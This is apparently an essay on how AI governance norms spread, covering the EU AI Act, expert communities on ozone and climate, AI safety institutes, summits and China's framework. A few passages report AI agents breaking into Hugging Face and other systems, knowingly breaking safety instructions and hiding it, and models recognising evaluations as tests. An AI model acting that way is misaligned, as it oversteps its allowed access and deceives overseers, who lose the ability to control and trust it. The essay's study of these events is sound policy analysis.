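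The cheapest way for a company to treat Europe as a separate market is to release a model there later, and companies have done so. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, compared 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Eleven per cent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the figure for Britain was 7 per cent. Meta delayed or withheld about 26 per cent of its releases in the EU.

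They tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases they found to regulation. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially to training on personal data. CEPA gives the example of Meta, which paused its plan to train on Europeans' public posts after the Irish privacy regulator objected, and then decided not to launch some new models in Europe. Data protection law, which did the most to establish the Brussels effect, has therefore also given AI developers their strongest reason to treat Europe separately.

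The Centre's researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed model releases in Europe. This is only mildly reassuring, because their data end two months before the Commission could enforce the rules. Delays had become rarer, and none of the models publicly released in the first five months of 2026 came late to Europe. If this continues, the assessment the EU requires before a model's European release will in practice happen before the model is released anywhere.

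A delay also hurts a frontier developer more than most companies, because a rival may release a better model within months. Europeans had to wait for the highest-ranked model only once, in 2024, when Claude 3 Opus reached Anthropic's European web app 71 days late. Business customers could already use it through Anthropic's programming interface.

So far, companies have mostly complied by writing documents. OpenAI filled in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) because the Act requires it, and doing so did not change the model. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* describes a governance framework that explains how the company's existing practices align with the Code and other new legal requirements. This is at most a modest de facto effect, because OpenAI had a safety framework before the EU required one, and the Code's drafters could draw on company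 frameworks. A stronger example would be a company that began using outside evaluators because of the Code and also used them for models it did not sell in Europe.

### What does it prove when a company cites the Act?

The most quoted evidence for a Brussels effect in AI comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which analysed disclosures by 2,973 companies and found that 47 per cent of those citing the EU AI Act have their headquarters outside the EU. Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, says these companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act.

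The number of companies behind that percentage is small. Only 13 per cent of the sample have a formal framework for governing AI, and 53 per cent of those cite the Act:

2,973 × 0.13 × 0.53 ≈ 205 companies

If 47 per cent of these are outside the EU, that is about 96 companies, or 3 per cent of the whole sample. American companies make up 35 per cent of that group, or about 34 firms. The foundation itself says the effect is not yet broad.

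The 47 per cent figure would also be easier to interpret alongside the share of the whole sample from outside the EU. If three-quarters of the companies were based elsewhere, European companies would be citing the Act more than three times as often as the others.

Hajdari's article notes that the Act covers any company whose AI systems people use in the EU, even if the company is based elsewhere. An American software company that cites the Act may therefore be telling investors about a law it has to obey, as it would mention European tax. That is evidence of the EU's control over its own market. A citation cannot show the Brussels effect, which requires the company to treat customers in Texas or Brazil the same way.

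The same data include some evidence on how companies behave, and it is not encouraging. Only 12.4 per cent of companies worldwide require a person to review individual AI decisions. Companies outside the EU that cite the Act do better than EU companies on basics such as board oversight, but this may be because large, careful companies are more likely both to have such oversight and to mention the Act.

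### Have other governments copied it?

Siegmann and Anderljung expected some governments to copy parts of the Act because they saw it as a good model, and others to do so to reduce trade friction with the EU. They thought the EU could also promote the Act in international negotiations or reward adoption. They considered China more likely to copy parts of it than the United States, because China had borrowed from European law before. They also expected companies to apply some high-risk rules abroad, for instance to medical devices. Nobody can check that part of the forecast properly until the postponed rules take effect.

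Others worry about what will spread if the forecast is right. Crum summarises an argument by Almada and Radu (2024) that the Act tries to protect fundamental rights through product-safety law. A manufacturer can test whether a toy could choke a child, but it is much harder to test whether an AI system is fair or respects democracy. Countries that copied the Act might therefore wrongly believe they had protected people's rights. This objection is weaker for frontier safety, where the main duties are to test for dangerous capabilities.

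Crum doubts that the EU will lead. He expects experimentalist governance, in which several governments facing the same uncertain problem try different rules and borrow what works from each other. He argues that the risks of AI are less well understood than those of data collection, and that the EU's AI Act leaves many details to be settled later. He also notes that the declaration from the Paris summit of February 2025 echoed many of the Act's concerns without naming it as a source.

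The laws that other countries have passed or drafted since 2024 mostly support Crum:

| Country | What happened | Resemblance to the AI Act | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Law in force since January 2026 | Special duties for "high-impact" uses and for the largest models | Fines of at most 30 million won, about $20,000, after a grace period |
| Japan | Law passed in May 2025 | Little | Promotes AI and has no penalties |
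| Vietnam | Law passed in December 2025 | Sorts AI systems by risk | Stronger emphasis on building a domestic industry |
| Kazakhstan | Law signed in November 2025 | Levels of risk and some banned uses | Hosts no frontier developer |
| Brazil | The Senate passed a bill in December 2024 | Levels of risk, banned uses and rights for people affected | A bill when the Senate passed it, with the lower house still to vote |

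South Korea's law is the most important of these for frontier safety because it requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks. But it uses the American threshold of 10^26 operations instead of the EU's 10^25. Korean officials seem to have learned from both the EU and the United States, as Crum would expect. The maximum fine is too small to matter to a frontier developer.

The AI Act's high-risk categories have clearly spread further than its rules for the most capable models. One reason may be that few countries have a frontier developer to regulate. Another is that the EU offers countries that copy the AI Act no equivalent of the free data transfers available under the GDPR. A government that copied the GDPR could help its companies do business with Europe, whereas a Korean developer has to comply with the AI Act in Europe whatever Korean law requires.

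American developers have not given Europe much credit. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) points out that when Amodei asked for outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver in September 2026, he did not mention that Europe had written much of this into law a year earlier. His company had signed the Code, so he may have known the European rules well and still reached the same idea from watching his own models.

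The safety chapter may have more influence than the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the chapter could shape what governments everywhere expect of frontier developers. A government can copy its testing practices without adopting the rest of European AI law, and nearly all leading American developers have already agreed to follow the chapter.

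## What can expert communities do to spread safety norms?

The European Commission put independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, in charge of drafting its safety chapter. Governments often turn to outside experts when a problem is too technical for their own officials, and these experts can then shape what a government thinks it wants. Peter Haas, an American political scientist, developed a theory of this influence in the early 1990s, mainly from environmental cases.

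Haas (1992) uses the term "epistemic community" for a group of professionals with recognised expertise in some field who share four things: values, beliefs about what causes the problem, ways of judging whether a claim is true, and a policy they want governments to adopt. Economists as a whole don't qualify because they have similar training but no shared policy goal, although Keynesians might.

Haas distinguishes epistemic communities of experts from interest groups by what they would do if new findings undermined their account of a problem's causes. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate, while an interest group would carry on. In the whaling negotiations, the scientists who studied whales formed an epistemic community, but the industry's managers and the environmental campaigners did not.

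### Why ministers listen

Ministers usually know roughly what they want and who their allies are, but they are much less sure when told that a gas in refrigerators may be destroying the ozone layer. Haas argues that experts gain influence in this kind of uncertainty, especially after a shock has upset the usual routines. They can explain what causes what and who stands to lose, and they can narrow a minister's choice by ruling out options that won't work.

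Some ministers consult experts to justify a decision they have already made, or to have somebody to blame if it fails. Haas thinks experts can still push a policy further than those ministers intended.

Advice is easy to ignore once a crisis has passed, so experts need posts in ministries and international secretariats, where they can draft rules and brief new ministers. Between 1972 and 1982, 118 countries set up agencies for the environment and natural resources, which gave ecologists places to work in government. Officials in such posts can then spread norms by persuading their counterparts in other countries.

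Haas admits that this influence has limits. When the evidence is ambiguous and the experts split into factions, politics tends to decide the matter. Powerful states can also ignore advice they dislike. The evidence for the theory is narrow too. As Cross (2013) complained in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, most researchers have looked at scientists and at one case at a time.

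### Ecologists in the Mediterranean ministries

In 1975 governments around the Mediterranean adopted a joint plan against pollution, although several of them were enemies. They signed protocols in 1976 on dumping from ships and aircraft and on emergencies such as oil spills. In 1980 they signed a more expensive protocol on pollution from cities, farms and factories. The UN Environment Programme, which ran the plan, paid for equipment and training in the region's marine laboratories.

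Haas found in *Saving the Mediterranean* (1990) that governments adopted stronger measures where ecologists and like-minded officials had gained posts. One example is Algeria, whose president, Houari Boumediene, said in the early 1970s that he was against improving the environment if it meant less bread for Algerians. The country did not join the convention until 1981. Algerian marine scientists then took part in the programme and advised their government, which set up an environment agency and came to support pollution controls.

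Algeria's government had opposed the policy before the scientists gained influence. This is good evidence against the objection that the governments that hire ecologists are those that already want a clean sea. But Algeria is only one country, and its coast was getting dirtier and its cities larger in the same years, which could also explain the government's change of position.

The coalition was also wider than the community. Haas notes that other natural scientists allied themselves with the ecologists without sharing all their beliefs.

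### Two explanations of the ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 Joseph Farman's team at the British Antarctic Survey reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, in Montreal, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they agreed to phase them out completely.

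In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas credits an epistemic community with helping to bring about the ban. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart based on his account, includes Molina, Rowland and Farman, but also Robert Watson of NASA and Richard Benedick of the State Department, who led the American negotiators. Haas describes how members gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and in some places took over the channels through which decisions were made. He argues that they mattered most by influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest producer, because other governments and firms then had to adjust.

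The rival explanation is about costs. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002), in *National Self-interest*, sort countries by how much the environmental damage hurts them and how much it costs them to stop it:

| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost of cutting pollution | Bystanders | Pushers, who want strict rules |
| High cost of cutting pollution | Draggers, who resist them | Intermediates |

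The scheme largely predicted which side countries took on ozone. The United States had strong reasons to act because it had many fair-skinned people at risk of skin cancer. Sunstein (*Of Montreal and Kyoto*, 2007) points out that cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the country even if no other country did. American officials put the cost of the treaty at about $21 billion and the benefits at more than a trillion.

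DuPont had its own reasons for coming out in favour of international limits on CFCs in 1986. It had spent about $70 million on finding substitutes in the late 1970s, and *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) reports that it revived the programme in 1986. *There's money in the air* (Maxwell and Briscoe) argues that regulation promised DuPont new and more profitable markets when CFCs were earning less. The paper treats companies' claim that they had merely "followed the science" as an oversimplification.

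The timing of DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs suggests that the experts' findings influenced it more than commercial interests did. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three US senators that the evidence did not justify a drastic cut in CFCs. On 15 March a panel led by Watson reported that ozone had already thinned over the northern hemisphere, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Its commercial position can hardly have changed in three weeks.

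Countries' positions on ozone fit the cost explanation better. British and American officials could read the same papers, and a British team had found the ozone hole, yet Britain was much slower to accept limits. Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, note that the two countries swapped places on climate. Falkner describes a similar swap within the ozone talks. DuPont expanded production of HCFCs, substitutes that still damage ozone, though less. Britain's ICI moved faster to HFCs, which contain no chlorine. By the early 1990s most European governments wanted an early end to some of the transitional chemicals, while the United States, which had once been the keenest to regulate, was more cautious.

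Neither expert warnings nor costs alone explain how governments responded to ozone loss. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta accept that governments act on the danger they perceive, and before 1974 nobody perceived a danger to the ozone layer. DuPont began looking for substitutes when the first warnings raised the threat of regulation, so its substitutes were also partly a response to the scientists. Experts seem to have determined whether and when governments treated ozone loss as a problem, and costs then strongly influenced which governments led and how strict the rules became.

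### The climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which governments set up in 1988, has produced far more scientific agreement than ozone researchers had in 1987. Hundreds of scientists write each assessment, and governments approve its summary line by line, so none of them can easily disown it later. In 2021 the panel called it "unequivocal" that humans had warmed the planet.

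The law has lagged far behind. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining a treaty that would exempt developing countries or seriously harm the American economy, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol that followed. Sunstein credits Kyoto with "only modest steps" towards stabilising emissions. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 per cent above their 1990 level.

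Cost explains much of this, since replacing fossil fuels affects every industry and household, whereas a few chemical companies could replace CFCs, but it doesn't explain everything. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta report that when Ian Rowlands tested their scheme on climate policy, only 11 of 24 countries behaved as predicted. The panel's work also reached law through the courts when Dutch judges took their emissions target from its figures.

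Frontier AI has few producers, as ozone-depleting chemicals did, but like fossil fuels it has no substitute. DuPont could sell its customers another refrigerant, but no developer has a less risky product that does everything a frontier model does. Judging by cost, experts should find it much easier to get governments to require tests, which are cheap compared with training a model, than to require a pause.

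### Who advises on AI, and who has used the advice?

Several expert bodies now work on AI, and Bengio has been involved in most of them. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit in 2023. The British technology ministry, DSIT, published the interim edition in 2024 as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which synthesizes existing research. DSIT published the first full edition in January 2025, before the Paris summit, and the second followed in February 2026. About thirty countries nominated advisers, but the chair has final responsibility for the text. This makes the report quicker to write than a climate assessment, but it also means that no government has formally endorsed the findings.

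The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members. Bengio chairs it with Maria Ressa, who had launched the red lines appeal at the UN. The panel's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, in time for the first UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. It covers seven fields, from the economy to human rights, and its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. In a statement quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio said that science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

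The panel's mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing any, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for action at the launch. "My message to governments is simple: do not wait," he said, according to UN News (2026).

On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Its main finding was that three conditions researchers had long named for losing control had now occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control. The simplest lesson it drew was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one was that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions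 and hide it.

The leaders' Call for Control, published the same day, asks for incident reporting and independent evaluation, two of the practices the panel recommends borrowing from aviation and medicine. The leaders must have settled their text before the brief came out, so the brief was probably not their source, though the scientists behind it may have been talking to them for months.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023, bring senior Chinese and Western researchers together in small meetings despite the rivalry between the United States and China. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines of a kind that a larger campaign later declined to name.

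The Singapore Consensus came from an April 2025 conference of more than a hundred participants from eleven countries, including staff of the leading American developers and researchers from Chinese institutions. It sets out research on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release, rather than a treaty or a list of prohibitions. Rivals could share this research because a better way of measuring danger doesn't give anyone a commercial lead.

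Legislators have mostly cited expert bodies indirectly. The legislators behind California's SB 53 credited the state's working group on frontier AI, which had drawn on the 2025 International AI Safety Report. The explanatory text of the EU's AI Act is vaguer, referring to risks that "international approaches" have identified, including loss of control and help with chemical and biological weapons.

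Expert communities can spread norms through technical standards, which laws often cite by name or number. In December 2023, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage their AI systems. Colorado's legislators named it in their 2024 law on high-risk AI as one way for a company to show that it had managed its risks properly. Anthropic was certified under it in January 2025. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks.

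Standards committees have a more regular way into law than famous scientists do. European committees are writing standards for the AI Act, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the legal duties those standards cover. The committees missed their original 2025 deadline, which is one reason legislators postponed the rules on high-risk uses. Certification also has limits, since an auditor who certifies a company under ISO/IEC 42001 checks its procedures and does not test whether its models are dangerous.

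The AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts best fits Haas's theory, though it has had the least publicity. The panel has the right to send the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model, and the Commission can respond by demanding information or evaluating the model itself. Panel members cannot work for AI developers. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, they met in person for the first time on 23 November 2026. These experts hold an office with legal powers, as the Algerian ecologists eventually did. Government safety institutes give other experts a similar official role.

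### What the ozone scientists had that AI experts lack

Haas's four features show where the AI experts fall short of the ozone scientists:

| What members share | Ozone scientists by 1988 | AI safety experts in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Protect people and nature from ultraviolet light | Prevent large-scale harm, with disputes over the attention due to present harms |
| Causal beliefs | Chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone | No agreement on how likely training is to produce models that escape control |
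| Tests of truth | Measurements that other teams could repeat | Evaluations that vary, and that models may recognise as tests |
| Policy aim | Phase out CFCs | Testing and reporting, with a split over pauses and red lines |

AI researchers disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent, but more than a third put it at 10 per cent or higher. Some well-known researchers, such as Yann LeCun, have dismissed the idea. The events of 2026 may have changed researchers' views, but a minister who dislikes one Turing Award winner's advice can still find another who disagrees with it.

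Haas would expect such splits to leave the decision to politics, and they also make it easier to attack the experts as partisans. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the UN panel has close ties to donors who financed the companies it assessed. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) objects that the panel's 40 members agreed on a definition of AI that leaves out the people who design and train it. Salvaggio expects policies built on that definition to overlook them too. A consensus text can be bland in ways that suit the companies, even if nobody involved works for one.

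Many AI experts work for AI companies, because the companies have the best models and pay the highest salaries. Company researchers took part in the Singapore conference and sit on standards committees. Working for a company does not make them wrong, and several of the most prominent warnings of 2026 came from employees who took some risk in giving them. But Haas's test for a true expert community is that its members give up a position when the evidence goes against it, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether an employee is free to do that.

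Expert communities also cannot easily see the evidence on AI safety, because a developer can withhold the records of what its agents did during a test. Chemical companies could not withhold the evidence of ozone loss. Farman's team found the ozone hole with an instrument on the ground in Antarctica, and NASA could check the finding against its own satellite records.

The last difficulty is the speed of AI progress. In July, the UN panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can do was doubling every four to seven months, according to the Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). By November, the evaluation group METR, measuring the length of mostly software tasks, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). Annual reports go out of date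 quickly at that pace. The panel warns that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. But governments have acted early in the past. They signed the Montreal Protocol two weeks before scientists announced the aircraft measurements that tied the Antarctic ozone hole to chlorine.

### Would agreement on tests be enough?

An expert community may not need to agree on very much to spread a norm. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, concluded that the American experts who created the idea of nuclear arms control were several factions with some common ground and common opponents. They still spread the idea to the Soviet Union.

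AI experts can agree on safety measures even when they disagree about the risk. A researcher who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent and one who thinks it is 30 per cent can both want developers to test models for help with biological weapons. The first expects reassuring results and the second expects alarming ones, but they don't have to settle their disagreement before testing begins. Incident reporting needs even less agreement, because pilots and doctors report near misses without first settling how dangerous flying or surgery is. Both duties also cost little, so the cost account and the expert account both suggest that they could spread.

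Experts who agree on how to measure a danger may still disagree about how much of it is too much, and governments would then be left again with companies setting their own thresholds. Ozone scientists could help negotiators agree on a percentage cut in ozone-depleting chemicals, but AI experts have no comparable number for the test results that should stop a release.

Reporting could narrow the disagreement over time by giving outsiders evidence that companies did not choose to publish. From 2027, California's emergency services office must publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents that developers report to it. The UN panel could have some of that evidence for its next annual report, which is due for the second UN dialogue in New York in May 2027.

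## Do governments and companies adopt norms because their peers have?

Ministers adopt some rules because an expert has convinced them of a danger, and others because the governments they compare themselves with already have them. Goodman and Jinks (2004), in *How to Influence States*, call the second process acculturation, meaning that officials conform for the sake of their country's standing, whatever they think of the rule.

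A government might pass a law on reporting AI incidents for several reasons. Its officials may have been persuaded that reporting prevents accidents. They may be acculturated, passing the law simply because they would be embarrassed to arrive at the next summit without one. They may also have learned from results, after waiting to see whether reporting worked in California. A persuaded government should keep the law even if others later repeal theirs, while one that wanted to fit in may follow them, and one that learned from results should reconsider if the results get worse.

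Britain's vote for the 1948 Genocide Convention shows officials conforming to protect their country's standing. *International Law and State Socialization* (Goodman and Jinks, 2005) describes the case, drawing on archival research by Brian Simpson. The British government thought the treaty unnecessary because genocide was already a crime, but no other government was so dismissive. Days before the vote, Britain's representative warned the foreign secretary that voting no would put the country in "a minority consisting of the Slav States and South Africa". Britain voted yes but did not join until 1970, because the Home Office objected to the treaty's effect on extradition, and staying out was less embarrassing while the United States had not ratified either.

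### Telling imitation from pressure and rivalry

A government that adopts its neighbour's policy may also be giving in to a stronger country or trying to keep its investors. In *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) start by assuming that governments decide independently, then look for evidence against that. They distinguish four ways in which one government's choice can affect another's, including "emulation", which largely overlaps with acculturation.

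| Mechanism | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Coercion | A powerful government or lender wanted the policy, and the countries that adopted it depended on that government or lender |
| Competition | Countries copy their direct rivals for trade and investment |
| Learning | Adoption rises after the policy has measurably succeeded elsewhere |
| Emulation | Countries copy those with a similar culture, or adopt what their professional networks promote, after researchers allow for the other three |

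In the same journal issue, researchers applied these tests to economic policies. Developing countries mostly signed investment treaties when their closest competitors had signed them, and a shared language or colonial past made no difference. Rich countries that cut their public workforces learned selectively, noticing evidence that smaller public sectors helped the economy and discounting evidence that larger ones did. In a later book, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons reported strong evidence for competition and emulation, and concluded that governments rarely have enough information to learn in the way economics textbooks assume.

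The test for emulation is the weakest of the four because it treats whatever the other three leave unexplained as imitation, including the effects of any cause the researchers forgot to measure.

Harrison (2024), in *International Norm Dynamics of AI Ethics*, applied this approach to AI by comparing European and American documents from 2018 to 2023. He found that the American documents moved towards the EU's idea of "trustworthy AI", which he attributes to emulation and competition. But both sides endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019, which could have given them the same vocabulary.

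### Science councils for countries with few scientists

Martha Finnemore, who later helped develop the life-cycle theory of norms, found a clearer case of imitation when she studied why so many states had set up ministries or councils to coordinate their scientific research (*International organizations as teachers of norms*, 1993).

Finnemore found no correlation between the pattern in which states adopted national science policy bodies and indicators of need, such as the number of scientists, the size of research budgets or the seriousness of military threats. If states had created these bodies because they needed them, the countries with the greatest need should have done so first. The Congo founded its national research council in 1963, when it reported having nine research scientists. Cameroon founded one in 1965, when it had eighty.

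The pattern did fit what UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, was doing. Around 1960 its officials began teaching governments that coordinating science was part of a modern state's job. They held regional conferences, published guides and sent consultants, and Finnemore lists fifteen countries where UNESCO had helped set up a science body or was doing so. In 1961 the UNESCO official Yvan de Hemptinne proposed an elaborate three-tier structure for Lebanon, which his superiors made him simplify. A Lebanese commission then drafted its own law, and he wrote a version that merged it with his proposal. Even governments that drafted their own laws mostly said a UNESCO conference had prompted them.

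This is good evidence of imitation because the other explanations fit badly. UNESCO could not punish a state for having no science council, investors had little reason to care, and most councils were too new for others to learn from their results. But Finnemore worked in UNESCO's archive, and she admits that this may have led her to overstate UNESCO's role. We also can't tell from founding dates what officials believed. Ministers in the Congo may have sincerely thought that a council would help them train more scientists, which would mean UNESCO had persuaded them rather than that they were imitating other states.

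### AI safety institutes

The closest parallel in AI is the government safety institute. Britain and the United States announced theirs within about a week of each other, around the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found that all three were technical government bodies that dealt only with the safety of advanced AI and had no power to regulate. They did research, worked on standards and cooperated with foreign counterparts, and testing models was central to all of it. By October 2024 seven jurisdictions had something similar:

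| Jurisdiction | Origin of the body | Funding known in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | New, from a task force set up in 2023 | £100 million until 2030 |
| United States | New, inside the standards agency NIST | $10 million for 2024–25 |
| Japan | New | Unclear |
| EU | The AI Office, which also enforces the AI Act | €46.5 million to set up |
| Singapore | An existing research centre, given a new role | $37 million to set up in 2022 |
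| Canada | New | C$50 million |
| France | An evaluation centre, with more emphasis on innovation | Unclear |

The wish to belong to a group explains the first AI safety institutes better than learning or coercion does, because there were no results yet to learn from and nobody threatened governments that lacked an institute. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, more than twenty countries endorsed the role of safety institutes, according to Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), and the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched an international network of them. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) lists ten initial members, including Kenya, which has no frontier developer, and Australia, which did not announce its own institute until a year after the network first met.

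The Congo is an imperfect comparison because it had only nine scientists and little science to coordinate, while a country without a frontier developer still has banks and hospitals that use frontier models. Imitation probably explains the name and design of these institutes better than it explains why governments wanted to test models at all.

The network had the same ten members in 2026 as in 2024, although All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* describes a second wave of institutes in countries including India, Germany, Brazil and Israel. The network produced its first guidance on best practice only in 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out everything a model can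 do. It should help governments that want common standards, but it is not meant to settle which results should stop a release.

Britain and the United States agreed in 2024 to develop a common approach to testing AI models and to carry out at least one joint exercise, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). That November they published the results of a joint test of an Anthropic model, which the company had let them examine before release.

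### Dropping the word "safety"

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, as Singhal notes, refocused it on national security and crime. In June the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to help protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. That December the institutes' international network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the change reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

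The two founders dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names, and within ten months the group had dropped it too, as would be expected if governments cared mainly about standing. But Singapore and Canada still called theirs AI safety institutes in 2026. Testing also continued under the new names, and the American centre reached agreements with more developers.

The commitment to the word was shallow, but government testing survived a change of president. A likely reason is that security officials want to know what the models can do. That motive should last longer than concern for standing among peers, but it gives officials little reason to publish what they find.

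### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Regular summits let governments see what their peers are doing. At the first, in Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, declared that the most capable models could cause serious harm through misuse or loss of control. Six months later, at the second, in Seoul, companies promised to withhold models whose risks they could not contain.

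After that, the subject widened with each host. France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration. India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later, where safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes. More than eighty countries and organisations, this time including the United States, endorsed the final declaration. Leading developers made new promises there, but to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the British minister Kanishka Narayan looked forward to a summit about "humanity, inclusive growth and a sustainable future".

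The safety commitments in the summit texts became weaker after Seoul. Each host chose an agenda that suited it, and many of the newer participants cared more about getting access to AI than about restraining it. Araujo and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that institutes with more emphasis on innovation might appeal to developing countries.

A wide membership can still be useful if officials conform to the groups they belong to. At least four of the network's ten members (Canada, Kenya, Singapore and, through the president of its Commission, the EU) signed the Call for Control on its first day, compared with about one in ten UN member states. Peer influence could explain this difference, but so could self-selection, because governments that join a testing network are already interested in testing.

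The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, is open to every member state, but it is a discussion forum and cannot adopt binding rules. Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, considers the UN the most representative platform. In a 2026 article in a journal published by Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Li acknowledges that governments still move gradually and by consensus while the technology accelerates, and recommends using "small cooperation" to drive "large mechanisms". The Seoul commitments started in a similar way, with sixteen companies. The main declarations of autumn 2026 came from outside both the UN dialogue and the AI summits, after AI agents had broken into real systems.

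### China adapts the norm

Amitav Acharya argued in *How Ideas Spread* (2004) that governments often rework foreign norms to fit beliefs they already hold, a process he called localization. In the 1990s, Southeast Asian governments accepted Western ideas about cooperative security because they could present them as an extension of ASEAN's informal consultations. In 1998 Thailand's foreign minister proposed that ASEAN members openly discuss one another's domestic problems when these affected their neighbours. Most of the other governments refused because ASEAN rested on the principle of non-interference.

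China is a good test of this idea. It signed the Bletchley Declaration but neither of the 2026 declarations, and it publishes its own AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published versions in 2024 and 2025 and a third on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 worked under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and the series carries out China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

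Some of the content would be familiar to Western safety researchers. The 2025 edition warned that future systems may "pose risks of competing with humanity for control", which Singhal thinks goes further than EU or Californian law. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes preventing loss of control in one of its five principles, and its preface warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself. A long appendix covers managing the risks of AI agents. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), explained that agents' actions online now have effects in the physical world.

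The framework's priorities are domestic. TC260 calls promoting innovation and development the first priority, and it opens its principles with the "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" idea of security that Xi Jinping has promoted since 2014. Wen describes the framework, which is not law, as a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies.

Localization is clearer in China's binding rules. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. These rules require testing before release, which the Call's signatories are still asking for, but the tests mainly check for politically sensitive and other banned content.

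Chinese companies have adapted the norm too. In December 2024 seventeen of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments through a government-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, be more open about their models and attack their own models to find weaknesses (red teaming). Unlike the companies that signed in Seoul, they did not promise to set thresholds beyond which they would withhold a model.

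*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is a report from the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led international body. Its contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax as well as foreign experts, and one of its three co-leads was a researcher from Cambridge. For the gravest risks, the contributors recommend testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance and keeping the option of shutdown. These recommendations overlap with duties in the two declarations that Beijing has not signed, although the contributors do not speak for their employers or the government. They consider crime, false information and failures of critical systems more pressing than catastrophe, whose triggers they say are poorly understood.

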